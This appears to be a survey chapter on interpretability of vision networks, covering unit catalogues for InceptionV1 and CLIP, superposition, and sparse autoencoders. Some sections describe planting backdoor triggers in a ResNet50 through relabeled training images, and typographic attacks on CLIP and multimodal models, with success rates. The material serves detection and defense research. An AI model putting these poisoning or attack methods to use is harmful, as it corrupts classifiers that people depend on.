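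Nobody has a list of InceptionV1's real mistakes, so nobody can know how many the atlas missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They retrained a ResNet50 so that twelve triggers, called trojans, each led to a wrong label.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the twelve worked |
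|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | a smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | a jaguar-skin style gives "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | a fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The natural objects most resemble the noodles. To plant one as a trigger, the researchers only relabeled training photographs that already contained the object, about one photograph in 1,500.

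They then tested nine tools that generate or search for revealing images. A hundred people saw the images from each tool, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together. Each person had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, which means they recognized the trigger in about 42% of cases after allowing for lucky guesses. No tool helped people find the style triggers.

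The results are discouraging for catalogues of units. Feature visualization with the Fourier representation, the method behind the usual pictures of InceptionV1, did not convincingly help. Another way of representing the image worked much better and was among the best tools on average, but only for pictures of the target class. Pictures of the ten units that most raised the class's score were less useful. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognizes a trigger through several units together, and those units also respond to many irrelevant things.

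That is close to the argument for atlases, but the benchmark didn't include one. An atlas made from ordinary photographs couldn't show the smiley face, since no vector in the sample would come from it. Forks do appear in ordinary photographs, so an atlas for "cicada" might well contain them. Attribution maps also depend on having suitable images. In a separate test, the researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a pasted trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

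The benchmark covers only twelve flaws, and the multiple-choice format gives people options they wouldn't have in practice. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find. But Casper and colleagues caution that failing this test doesn't prove a tool useless.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a new version of a patch generator beat the previous record of 49% in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries got all four right, while the entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon. Together, the tools tested so far have helped people find every pasted patch and natural object, but style triggers are still hard to find.

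Both entries that found all four secrets compared the altered network with an ordinary one and looked for differences, but that kind of comparison is rarely available. Someone investigating the baseball has no copy of InceptionV1 that is known to be free of the mistake. Two networks trained separately on ImageNet could differ in many harmless ways, and would probably share any mistake that comes from the data.

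### Evidence from CLIP

The networks in these tests are mostly older classifiers. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) provides evidence from a newer kind, versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the paper could describe a unit's effect on the output as a weighted sum of a few phrases. For one unit, the phrases include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds of a Bullmastiff's neck.

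If one of a unit's phrases fits the wrong class, the others are candidates for what to add to the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues had an image generator combine the right class with these unrelated things, and report that the pictures fooled CLIP at a significant rate. This weakness is like the one behind the baseball, except that the things sharing a unit don't need to look alike. It is also selective, because each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Written words are a much simpler way to mislead CLIP.

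Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-patch test on recent models that accept images. The patches are ordinary pictures, so the test would not require access to the models' weights, but making an atlas to find new patches would require that access.

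## Cataloguing CLIP, a model trained on images and text

CLIP learned from images on the internet and their captions, rather than from photographs with one label each, as InceptionV1 did. Its vision side turns an image into a list of numbers, and its language side does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption would get similar lists. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is most similar to the image's.

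Captions often name things that have no single identifying shape, such as a country or a comic-book character. Goh and his co-authors think this pushed the vision side towards more abstract features. Their standard example is unit 244 in a late layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the word "spider". Unit 483 of InceptionV1, in contrast, responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The researchers call units like 244 "multimodal", although the vision side receives only images, including images of words.

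### Pictures by theme, and search by text

A single synthetic picture summarizes a unit like this poorly, because the optimizer tends either to mix together the things that activate the unit or to show only one of them. *Faceted feature visualization* makes a separate picture for each theme, such as text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes or nature.

For the text theme, the researchers collected images of text and trained a small classifier to distinguish them from ordinary images, using the activations of an earlier layer. If g_i is one of those earlier activations, w_i the classifier's weight for it, and f the activation of the unit of interest, the optimizer raises

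f + Σ w_i · g_i · ∂f/∂g_i

The product g_i · ∂f/∂g_i is linear attribution, applied to a unit instead of a class. The extra term therefore rewards features that both belong to the theme and help excite the unit. Suppose an earlier detector of letter strokes has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5, and a detector of ruled paper has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0. If both have a weight of 1, the strokes add 1.5 and the paper adds nothing. Without the gradient, the paper would add 4 and the strokes 3. Goh and his co-authors found that this simpler version gave much worse pictures.

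The language side makes it possible to search for units with words. If we ignore positions in the image, the score for an image and a caption is roughly

logit ≈ Σ x_k · W_km · t_m / (|x| · |t|)

where x_k is the activation of unit *k*, t is the language side's list for the caption, W is a table of weights, and the sum runs over all *k* and *m*. For a given caption, the sum of W_km · t_m over *m* is how much unit *k* counts towards it. Ranking the units by this number finds those most relevant to a written query. The contribution notes credit Goh with a "zero-shot neuron search" that made units easy to discover, and it presumably works in this way.

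The search also works in reverse, where a program starts from one unit and keeps changing the caption to raise the score. For the happiness unit, one result was "love a smile like this !". Many of the results are half gibberish, and the published ones were selected from 28, so they are better for suggesting a description than for confirming it. The team also turned English words into images and recorded which words activated each unit most.

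OpenAI added the CLIP model RN50x4 to Microscope, with synthetic pictures, dataset examples and matching text for every unit. Bocini's rebuilt dataset has pictures and photographs but no text. Goh and his co-authors had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, and didn't know why.

### Families of units

The catalogue covers the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 units. The researchers sorted a selection of units from four CLIP models into families by hand, after looking at hundreds of images for each unit.

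| Family | Examples of what the units respond to |
|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ, as paintings, crosses and his written name |
| Regions | Australia; the US West Coast; the whole Northern Hemisphere |
| Emotions | happiness, as smiles and the word "joy" |
| Colours | yellow, including the words "banana" and "lemon" |
| Counting | several copies of the same person or thing |
| Typography | words ending in "-ing" |
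| Art styles | ways of drawing, rendering or photographing a scene |

Other families of units respond to religions, brands, holidays, periods of time and fictional universes. Region units respond to a region's place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and faces, and many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map. For 64 units, or 2.5% of the layer, the five English words that activated them most strongly were all geographic. Counting words that imply a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, the researchers estimated that about 4% of the layer's units were region units, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

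In a sample of 50 units from the layer, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to respond to several unrelated things that were each clear, and 6% to be uninterpretable. They made these judgements themselves, and with so few units, the true share of interpretable ones could be from 64% to 88%. In the two-photograph test with crowdworkers, CLIP models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

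Some units respond to several concepts that are oddly related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and his co-authors suggest that such concepts may overlap in one form, in this case spelling, and then extend to other forms, such as photographs, though they haven't ruled out coincidence.

### The evidence for one unit

The unit that the researchers examined most closely responds to Donald Trump. It responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, to "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they looked at.

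To check the label, they repeated the blind sorting test that Cammarata had used on the curve detector 3b:379. They used about 650 images, ranging from those that inhibited the unit most to those that excited it most, and had to check millions of images to find enough extreme examples. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

That figure measures how often a very strong response comes from a picture of Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces one. If 92 of 100 images with responses above 30 showed him, and the collection contained 10,000 pictures of him, the threshold would still miss more than 99% of them. The researchers therefore also tested the opposite direction. They searched the web for photographs of 11 public figures giving speeches, removed any without a clear face, and measured the unit's response to each person.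 The unit tended to respond more strongly to people one would associate more closely with Trump.

Unexpectedly, images related to black and gay rights consistently inhibited the unit. The labelled set contained only four such images, so the researchers also took the top ten results from each of two image searches, "black rights" and "gay rights", without checking the activations first. These images produced totals of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags gave −4 or lower, while a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists gave −2.5. These totals show something about the unit's inputs, but the network replaces negative totals with zero, so the difference between −2.5 and −6 has no effect on later steps.

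### Names that fit only the strongest responses

As with the curve detectors, weak responses far outnumber the strong ones that people usually use to name a unit. If the number of images above a given activation halved with every two standard deviations, for example, about 1,000 times as many images would exceed 10 standard deviations as would exceed 30. A name that fits nearly every image above 30 could therefore be wrong for most of the images the unit responds to.

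Goh and his co-authors found this problem in what they call the East Africa unit, for which they labelled more than 400 images. Its strongest responses are mostly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium responses, which are far more common, seem to be mostly to ethnicity. They suggest that every picture of a person carries weak evidence of ethnicity, while a flag is rare but decisive. The geographic part of the name is also doubtful, since the unit responds more strongly to "Ghana", the name of a West African country, than to any other country name.

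The "mental illness" unit is a milder case. It responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "therapy", but at lower activations it represents ordinary sadness. So the objection is sound for at least some units, and it matters most for understanding how a unit affects typical images. The researchers published the labelled plots for only a few units, and readers can't tell from a family name alone whether a unit responds to a different subject at lower activations.

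### The comparison with "Halle Berry" neurons

In 2005, the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues described neurons in human patients that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person. The best known responded to Halle Berry, even in costume, and to her name but not to other names. OpenAI pointed out that CLIP's units resemble neurons recorded in epilepsy patients in other ways too, with units that respond to emotions, animals and famous people.

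Unit 244 and the Halle Berry neuron both respond to one subject in several forms, but unit 244 is less selective because it responds to ordinary spiders as well as to Spider-Man. The researchers could search thousands of units for the closest match, so a striking example doesn't show that such units are typical. CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units rather than a separate unit for each person. The closest unit the researchers found to a Jennifer Aniston neuron was one for the television series *Friends*.

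Quiroga told *New Scientist* that the exciting thing about the human neurons was how visual information connects to memory. Goh and his co-authors left that part out of their main quotation as less relevant, but it is a real difference, because their experiments didn't examine memory. They were otherwise careful with the comparison, avoiding the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage overinterpretation and preferring to think of the units as visual versions of topics. OpenAI's announcement went further and suggested that abstraction may be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision, but the evidence shows similar responses, which different mechanisms could produce.

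### Adding emotions together

CLIP can recognize more emotions than it has emotion units, and the researchers wanted to know how. For each of many emotion words, they calculated how much every unit counts towards captions such as "i am feeling jealous". They then looked for the few units that best distinguish that emotion from the others, and removed by hand those that respond to fragments of text. The results read like sums:

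| Emotion | Units |
|---|---|
| jealous | success + grumpy |
| bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| interested | question mark + heart |
| inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| surprised | celebration + shocked |

These units distinguish each emotion from the others on the list, so they may not be the only ones that count towards its caption. To check the sums, the researchers gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the most important unit in each sum, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This supports the first term of each sum but doesn't test the combination.

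They also used non-negative matrix factorization to group all the emotion words. With two groups, the result roughly matched two standard scales in psychology, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. With seven groups, it nearly matched a well-known list of emotions that includes happy, sad, fearful and angry. The words came from a chart that psychologists use to classify feelings, which may account for some of the resemblance.

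### What the units do to the output

Individual units can contribute a lot to classification. A simple classifier that used an average of only three per ImageNet class had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Units for birds supported the classes "bald eagle", "magpie" and "albatross", even though CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's hierarchy of classes.

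Measuring what a unit does is harder in versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many units encode the same concept, so others compensate when one is removed. When they replaced the activations of the units in one layer of ViT-B-32 with averages and let the rest of the network respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. They then averaged out only what the units contribute to the output through later attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and held everything else fixed so that nothing could compensate. Accuracy was then 29.6%. Switching off a unit can therefore understate its role. The problem should be smaller for the catalogued units of RN50x4, because only one attention step lies between them and the output.

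### Troubling associations and the decision to publish

Some of the emotion sums include units that should have nothing to do with the emotion. "Accepted" includes an LGBT unit, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. OpenAI also reported a Middle East unit (1895) associated with terrorism and an immigration unit (395) that responds to Latin America. Unit 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

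The link with terrorism extends beyond one unit. Goh and his co-authors turned words into images, recorded the activations for each, and subtracted the average for 10,000 English words, because all images of black text on white produce similar activations. The result for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, but other pairs of words scored high too.

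A unit for a sensitive topic doesn't by itself make a model prejudiced. The researchers point out that a unit for hate speech could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. The emotion sums are more worrying than the units alone because they show that sensitive units influence the choice of caption.

The researchers put warnings at the start of the sections on people, emotions and regions, and described their findings as frankly as they could. OpenAI published the weights of RN50x4 and RN101 so that others could investigate them. At the time, it was still deciding whether to release larger versions, and it has since released some, including ViT-L-14.

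### When a written label changes the answer

Since the same unit can respond to a thing and to its name, a written name alone might change CLIP's answer. OpenAI taped a note with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP's confidence in this label was even higher than its confidence in the apple label without the note. The researchers call this a *typographic attack*.

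They don't give a success rate for "iPod" over many images, only an example in which a meerkat with the word written across it eight times became an iPod with 95.5% confidence. For other words, they added eight copies in fixed positions to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the target became the top label:

| Written text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
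| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers' best attack worked 97% of the time. They found the attack text ("trash", "meow" and dollar signs) by looking through CLIP's units. Unit 1330, for instance, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. This is good evidence for the catalogue's descriptions, because the researchers used the units to find text that didn't name the target classes.

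Labels can also help CLIP. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted the correct handwritten label onto small test photographs, and accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to calling the apple example a simple mistake. He argued that CLIP might well represent an apple with a note on it, but that it can output only one class name, which hides what else it has detected. Commenters pointed him to demonstrations in which more informative captions greatly reduced the effect. His objection is reasonable as a claim about what CLIP represents, but someone who relies on its labels still gets the wrong label.

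### Written labels in 2025 and 2026

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects next to a handwritten note. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. As a control, the researchers covered the writing but left the note in place. Across 99 models similar to CLIP, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more.

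| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.76% | 36.61% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

Guessing would give 50%, so OpenAI's own CLIP models usually chose the written word over the object. The last four models combine a vision model with a language model that answers questions. Both LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 to process images, but the one with the larger language model did much better. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't show how the newest models behave.

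Training data also makes a large difference. Versions of one CLIP design that one team trained on different datasets ranged from 68% to 92% with the writing visible. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes the bias to captions that repeat the words in an image instead of describing its contents.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the effect to a few attention heads in the later half of CLIP's vision transformers. They scored each head by the share of its attention to image patches that went to patches with text. A head that gives text patches 0.3 of its attention and all other patches 0.2, for example, scores 0.6 for that image. They then switched off the heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, skipped any that didn't help, and stopped before ordinary accuracy fell by a full percentage point.

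Switching off at most about 10% of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words by up to 22 points, and lowered it on ordinary ImageNet photographs by less than one point. It also makes CLIP worse at reading, so Hufe and colleagues recommend it only where misleading text is a greater risk than missing useful text. They also found that simple classifiers could extract both the object and the written word from CLIP's late layers, which fits Shah's view that the word doesn't erase the object.

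Two later papers build on this approach. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies the heads without labelled data and reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the vision part of larger question-answering models also helps them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the effect in robots that handle household objects, where it could have physical consequences.

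These repairs target the attention heads of vision transformers. The catalogued RN50x4 is a convolutional network with a single attention layer at the end, so it has no comparable series of late heads to switch off.

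## What a list of single units leaves out

CLIP represents some emotions as sums of units, such as "success + grumpy" for jealousy, so a catalogue of its units has pages for success and grumpiness but none for jealousy. InceptionV1 may also represent many things with combinations of units. If it does, a catalogue of its single units has no pages for those things, and some of its pages mix several subjects.

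### Two units, three features

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated things. The example in *Zoom In* is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and furry legs. Its pictures show whiskers in one place and shiny bodywork in another, which don't look alike the way a baseball's stitching and a shark's teeth do. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that the unit does not detect some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

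Superposition is a hypothesis about why such units exist. It holds that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has only two units and has to represent cats, cars and violins. It could activate unit 1 for cats, unit 2 for cars, and both for violins. A later layer could then recover each feature with a simple formula, where u₁ and u₂ are the two activations:

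| In the image | u₁ | u₂ | Cat: max(0, u₁ − u₂) | Car: max(0, u₂ − u₁) | Violin: max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formulas work as long as only one of the three is present. If a cat and a car appear together, the later layer wrongly detects a violin. But if cats and cars each appear in 1% of image patches, independently of each other, both appear in only one patch in 10,000. The network therefore gains a third feature and makes this mistake only rarely. The example is crude, because a cat with an activation of 2 would also set off the violin formula. Real layers have hundreds of units, so they allow a great many combinations that barely overlap.

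A catalogue of this layer would have two pages, one for unit 1 showing cats and violins, and one for unit 2 showing cars and violins. Sorting each page's photographs by theme would make them easier to read, but there would still be no page for violins, and a reader might never realize that the layer represents violins separately from cats and cars.

### Units compared with other directions

Researchers describe a combination of units as a *direction*, which is a list of weights, one per unit. In the toy layer, the direction for violins is (1, 1). A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other unit. Researchers can therefore ask whether other directions are easier to understand than single units.

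In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the units of AlexNet with its *principal components*. A layer's first principal component is the direction in which its activation vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For each unit and component, the researchers chose points from the lowest value to the highest and showed the image patches whose activations were closest to each point.

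In a test of how readable these series were, 22 people saw two versions of each, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with units in every layer of AlexNet.

The other two tests measured how much of the layer each set of directions covers. In fc1, a late layer with 4,096 units, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in the activations, while accounting for as much with single units required the 2,782 most variable ones. Principal components by definition capture as much variation as any equally large set of directions can, so the units could not have captured more. The size of the gap is still informative, because there would be no gap if the units varied independently. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced the network's accuracy more than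 removing the top units, but this test has some of the same bias.

Principal components can't undo superposition, because a layer never has more components than units. The toy layer would have two components for its three features. The right-angle rule can also cause problems. In an earlier study, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and which side of the edge was darker. Principal components missed the angle, but independent component analysis, which has no right-angle rule, found all three properties. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, it also found all seven properties the researchers were looking for. They had taken those seven from the OpenAI team's descriptions of units, so this test of the alternative depended on a catalogue of units.

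*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that used directions from non-negative matrix factorization. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had used the same method to group the activations of one photograph. The experiment started from 80 units in each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorized the whole layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They recruited 481 people for the two-photograph test, with reference images for either the units or the directions.

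| Experiment | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

"Matched categories" means that the weakly activating reference images came from the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones. Without this, a participant could get the right answer just by noticing that one set shows fish and the other shows monkeys. Colin and colleagues consider the matching only partly successful. They also checked that the learned directions, which were clearer than the units, affected the networks' class scores about as much as the units did.

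The learned directions' advantage of four to nine points is real but modest. The procedure may have favored them, because it kept the direction that dominated the most photographs, and a theme shared by many photographs is probably easy to recognize. Each set of ten directions came from one unit's top photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a dictionary for a whole layer would be equally readable.

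The choice of directions also affected whether one network seemed easier to understand than the other. ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when compared by units, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points with learned directions. Comparing two networks' Microscope pages could therefore give the wrong answer about which is easier to understand if one network spreads its features over more units than the other.

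### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions for a whole layer, and the dictionary can be much longer than the list of units. Training works like this:

1. Run photographs through the network and collect activation vectors from one layer.
2. For each entry in the dictionary, calculate a weighted sum of the activations, as a unit in the next layer would.
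3. Limit how many entries are active. One method keeps the *k* largest sums and sets the others to zero. Another sets negative sums to zero and adds a penalty for the total of the rest.
4. Multiply each entry's direction by its remaining value and add the results together to rebuild the original vector.
5. Measure how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, and adjust the weights and directions to reduce the error.
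6. Repeat, often for billions of vectors.

In symbols, the rebuilt vector is

x′ = b + Σ z_i · d_i

where d_i is the direction of entry *i*, z_i is its value and b is a constant. With a penalty, training minimizes

|x − x′|² + λ · Σ z_i

where λ sets the importance of having few active entries.

The limit in step 3 can separate features in superposition. Suppose the dictionary for the toy layer contains cat (1, 0), car (0, 1) and violin (0.71, 0.71), each with a length of 1. The vector (1, 1) equals one cat plus one car, a total of 2, but it also equals 1.41 violins. The violin needs fewer entries and has the lower total, so either version of the limit favours it. An autoencoder would therefore describe a patch with a cat and a car as a violin, because the layer produces the same vector for both.

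Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. After training, researchers picture and describe each entry as they would a unit.

### New curves and divided units

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, whose units OpenAI's researchers had already sorted into families. The autoencoders' dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as there were units. In the layer mixed3b, she used only the units with a 5×5 window, which include the well-studied curve detectors. Most positions in a photograph show background and activate few units strongly, so she sampled strongly active positions more often.

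Gorton then tested the network on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for single units. Some entries responded much as the known curve detectors do. Others responded to curves at orientations where no unit did, filling several gaps between the known detectors. The layer evidently had information about those curves, spread over units whose pages wouldn't have suggested it.

The autoencoders also divided units with mixed meanings. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which OpenAI's team could not place in any family, contributed to entries for changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrasts and complicated edges. Unit 3b:376 detects boundaries but responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. The dictionary seems to divide it into a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur.

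The most closely examined example is 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of its three main entries, two each responded to one of the curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake by the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty. The double-curve entry grew weaker and the single-curve entries grew stronger. This supports her suspicion, because if the two curves usually appeared together in photographs, one combined entry would incur less of the penalty than two separate ones, and a larger penalty should have made it stronger.

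Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples that she thinks are typical, without measuring how many units divide this neatly. She also trained each autoencoder on only one group of windows, which misses whatever the network spreads across several groups. When she later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, no entry lay entirely within the 5×5 group, and even the most concentrated entry had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

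Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to the blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic units are a greater obstacle. He trained the autoencoders on whole layers, with 32 dictionary entries active at a time and 16 entries for every unit, so the 512 units of mixed4c had 8,192 entries. In mixed4b he found entries for animals facing left or right, or standing on one side of the picture. Entries in mixed4d and mixed4e were often specific to one breed of dog.

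He also traced a path through three layers. Entries for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to one for animals' faces in mixed4c, which leads to entries for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. This resembles the path for dogs' heads that Olah's team had found by studying units.

Bozoukov's main claim is that each group of windows specializes in certain subjects, with the 5×5 group in several layers concentrating on animals. Some of the evidence is weak. The mixed4c entry for animals' faces has around 40% of its norm in the 5×5 group, which contains 64 of the 512 units. If "norm" means the square root of the sum of squares, a direction spread evenly over the layer would have about 35% there. Like Gorton, he gives examples rather than a full survey. He trained the dictionaries on the ten strongest positions in each photograph, so they may describe backgrounds poorly.

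### Curves as one continuous feature

Even with Gorton's new curve detectors, it is unclear how many there are in total, because a curve can face in any direction and a longer dictionary could always add another entry between two existing ones.

Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. If an autoencoder's dictionary has eight entries spaced 45 degrees apart and it can use only one at a time, a curve halfway between two entries is 22.5 degrees from the nearest. That entry leaves 15% of the vector's squared length unexplained. With 16 evenly spaced entries, at most 4% is unexplained. A researcher using the larger dictionary would report twice as many curve detectors in the same network.

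A *block-sparse* method avoids this by giving each entry a small group of directions, called a block. The method limits how many blocks are active at once, but an active block can use any combination of its directions. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a block that covers the whole circle. The block's overall strength shows whether there is a curve, and the position within the block shows which way the curve faces.

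In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on InceptionV1 and found that a single block stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation. They argue that units and autoencoder entries both split one continuous representation into separate pieces, and that the method determines how many pieces there are. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and one co-author, Nick Cammarata, led the original work on curve detectors.

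They had allowed this block 16 directions, far more than a circle needs, to see how it would use them. As the drawn curve turns, the block's output follows a closed path, which one can write as a sum of repeating patterns:

m(θ) = Σ [p_ω · cos(ωθ) + q_ω · sin(ωθ)]

Here ω is the number of times a pattern repeats in a full turn, and p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors. The patterns with ω = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, a concentration that Fel and colleagues report is far from random. The formula alone proves nothing, because one can write any closed path as a sum like this. The ω = 1 pattern distinguishes all orientations. The ω = 2 pattern is the same for a curve and its upside-down version, which could explain why some curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 also respond to both.

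This is compatible with the earlier descriptions of curve detectors. Unit 3b:379 still responds to curves in one orientation, and units in the next layer still receive its activation through their own weights. But the number of such units, ten, may mean little, like the number of marks on a compass. Gorton filled gaps in a list of detectors, but the layer as a whole may have had no gaps.

The curve family was also the safest test case, because researchers already knew what they should find. For a more general test, Fel and his co-authors made artificial data by adding together points from lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Their methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Since they had built the data to match the assumptions of block sparsity, this result shows only that the methods work when those assumptions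 hold.

The correct way to decompose real activations is unknown, so descriptions were compared by the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy, including the bits for naming the active entries. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and four blocks active, naming the active blocks takes about 35 bits, while naming any 12 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 110. For DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. So the result isn't confined to curves, although people won't necessarily understand a short description.

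### Reasons to keep the units

Units are part of the network, so researchers don't have to train anything else to find them or choose how many a layer should have, and everyone who studies the same network finds the same units.

In InceptionV1, a unit is more meaningful than a randomly chosen direction, though researchers sometimes argue that superposition removes this difference. The network replaces negative totals with zero separately for each unit, which gives units a role in its calculations that other directions don't have. Many units are also readable, and the curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors have withstood demanding tests.

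A catalogue could also keep its units and describe them better. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes describing each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, and testing the description by how well it predicts the unit's activation on new images. A page for 4e:55 might then read "3 × cat face + 2 × front of a car", and a program could check the numbers. This would suit polysemantic units, as well as units that respond strongly to one subject and weakly to another. A feature that exists only as a combination of units would still not have a page.

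### Problems with learned dictionaries

Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same layer produce inconsistent dictionary entries. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by requiring each entry to be a weighted average of typical activation vectors from real images. This keeps the dictionary close to what the model produces and makes it more reproducible. Researchers still have to choose the size of the dictionary and how many entries can be active, and Gorton's work on 3b:359 shows how such a choice can change the result.

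Some dictionary entries are never active, so their pages in a catalogue would be blank. Bozoukov cites a dictionary for a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million entries were ever active, and says the unused share can reach 90%. To reduce the number of unused entries, he made the encoder and decoder share weights.

The rebuilt vectors are also imperfect. The dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* accounts for just over 88% of the variation in its model's activations, so up to 12% of it does not appear on any page. *Structuring Sparsity* gives some idea of how much this matters by gradually coarsening DINOv3's activations. Classifying images and marking out objects were almost unaffected until the accuracy of the activations fell to about 80%, while estimating depth needed about 90%. But coarsening affects all activations in a similar way, whereas an autoencoder may drop a rare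 feature completely with little effect on the average.

Clear pictures don't settle these questions. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relies too much on intuition, and used methods based on single units as one of their two main examples. A tidy page for a dictionary entry can also lead readers to rely on intuition. The tests for units (drawn patterns, weaker activations, removal) apply to learned directions too, but few of the thousands of entries in existing dictionaries have been tested this way.

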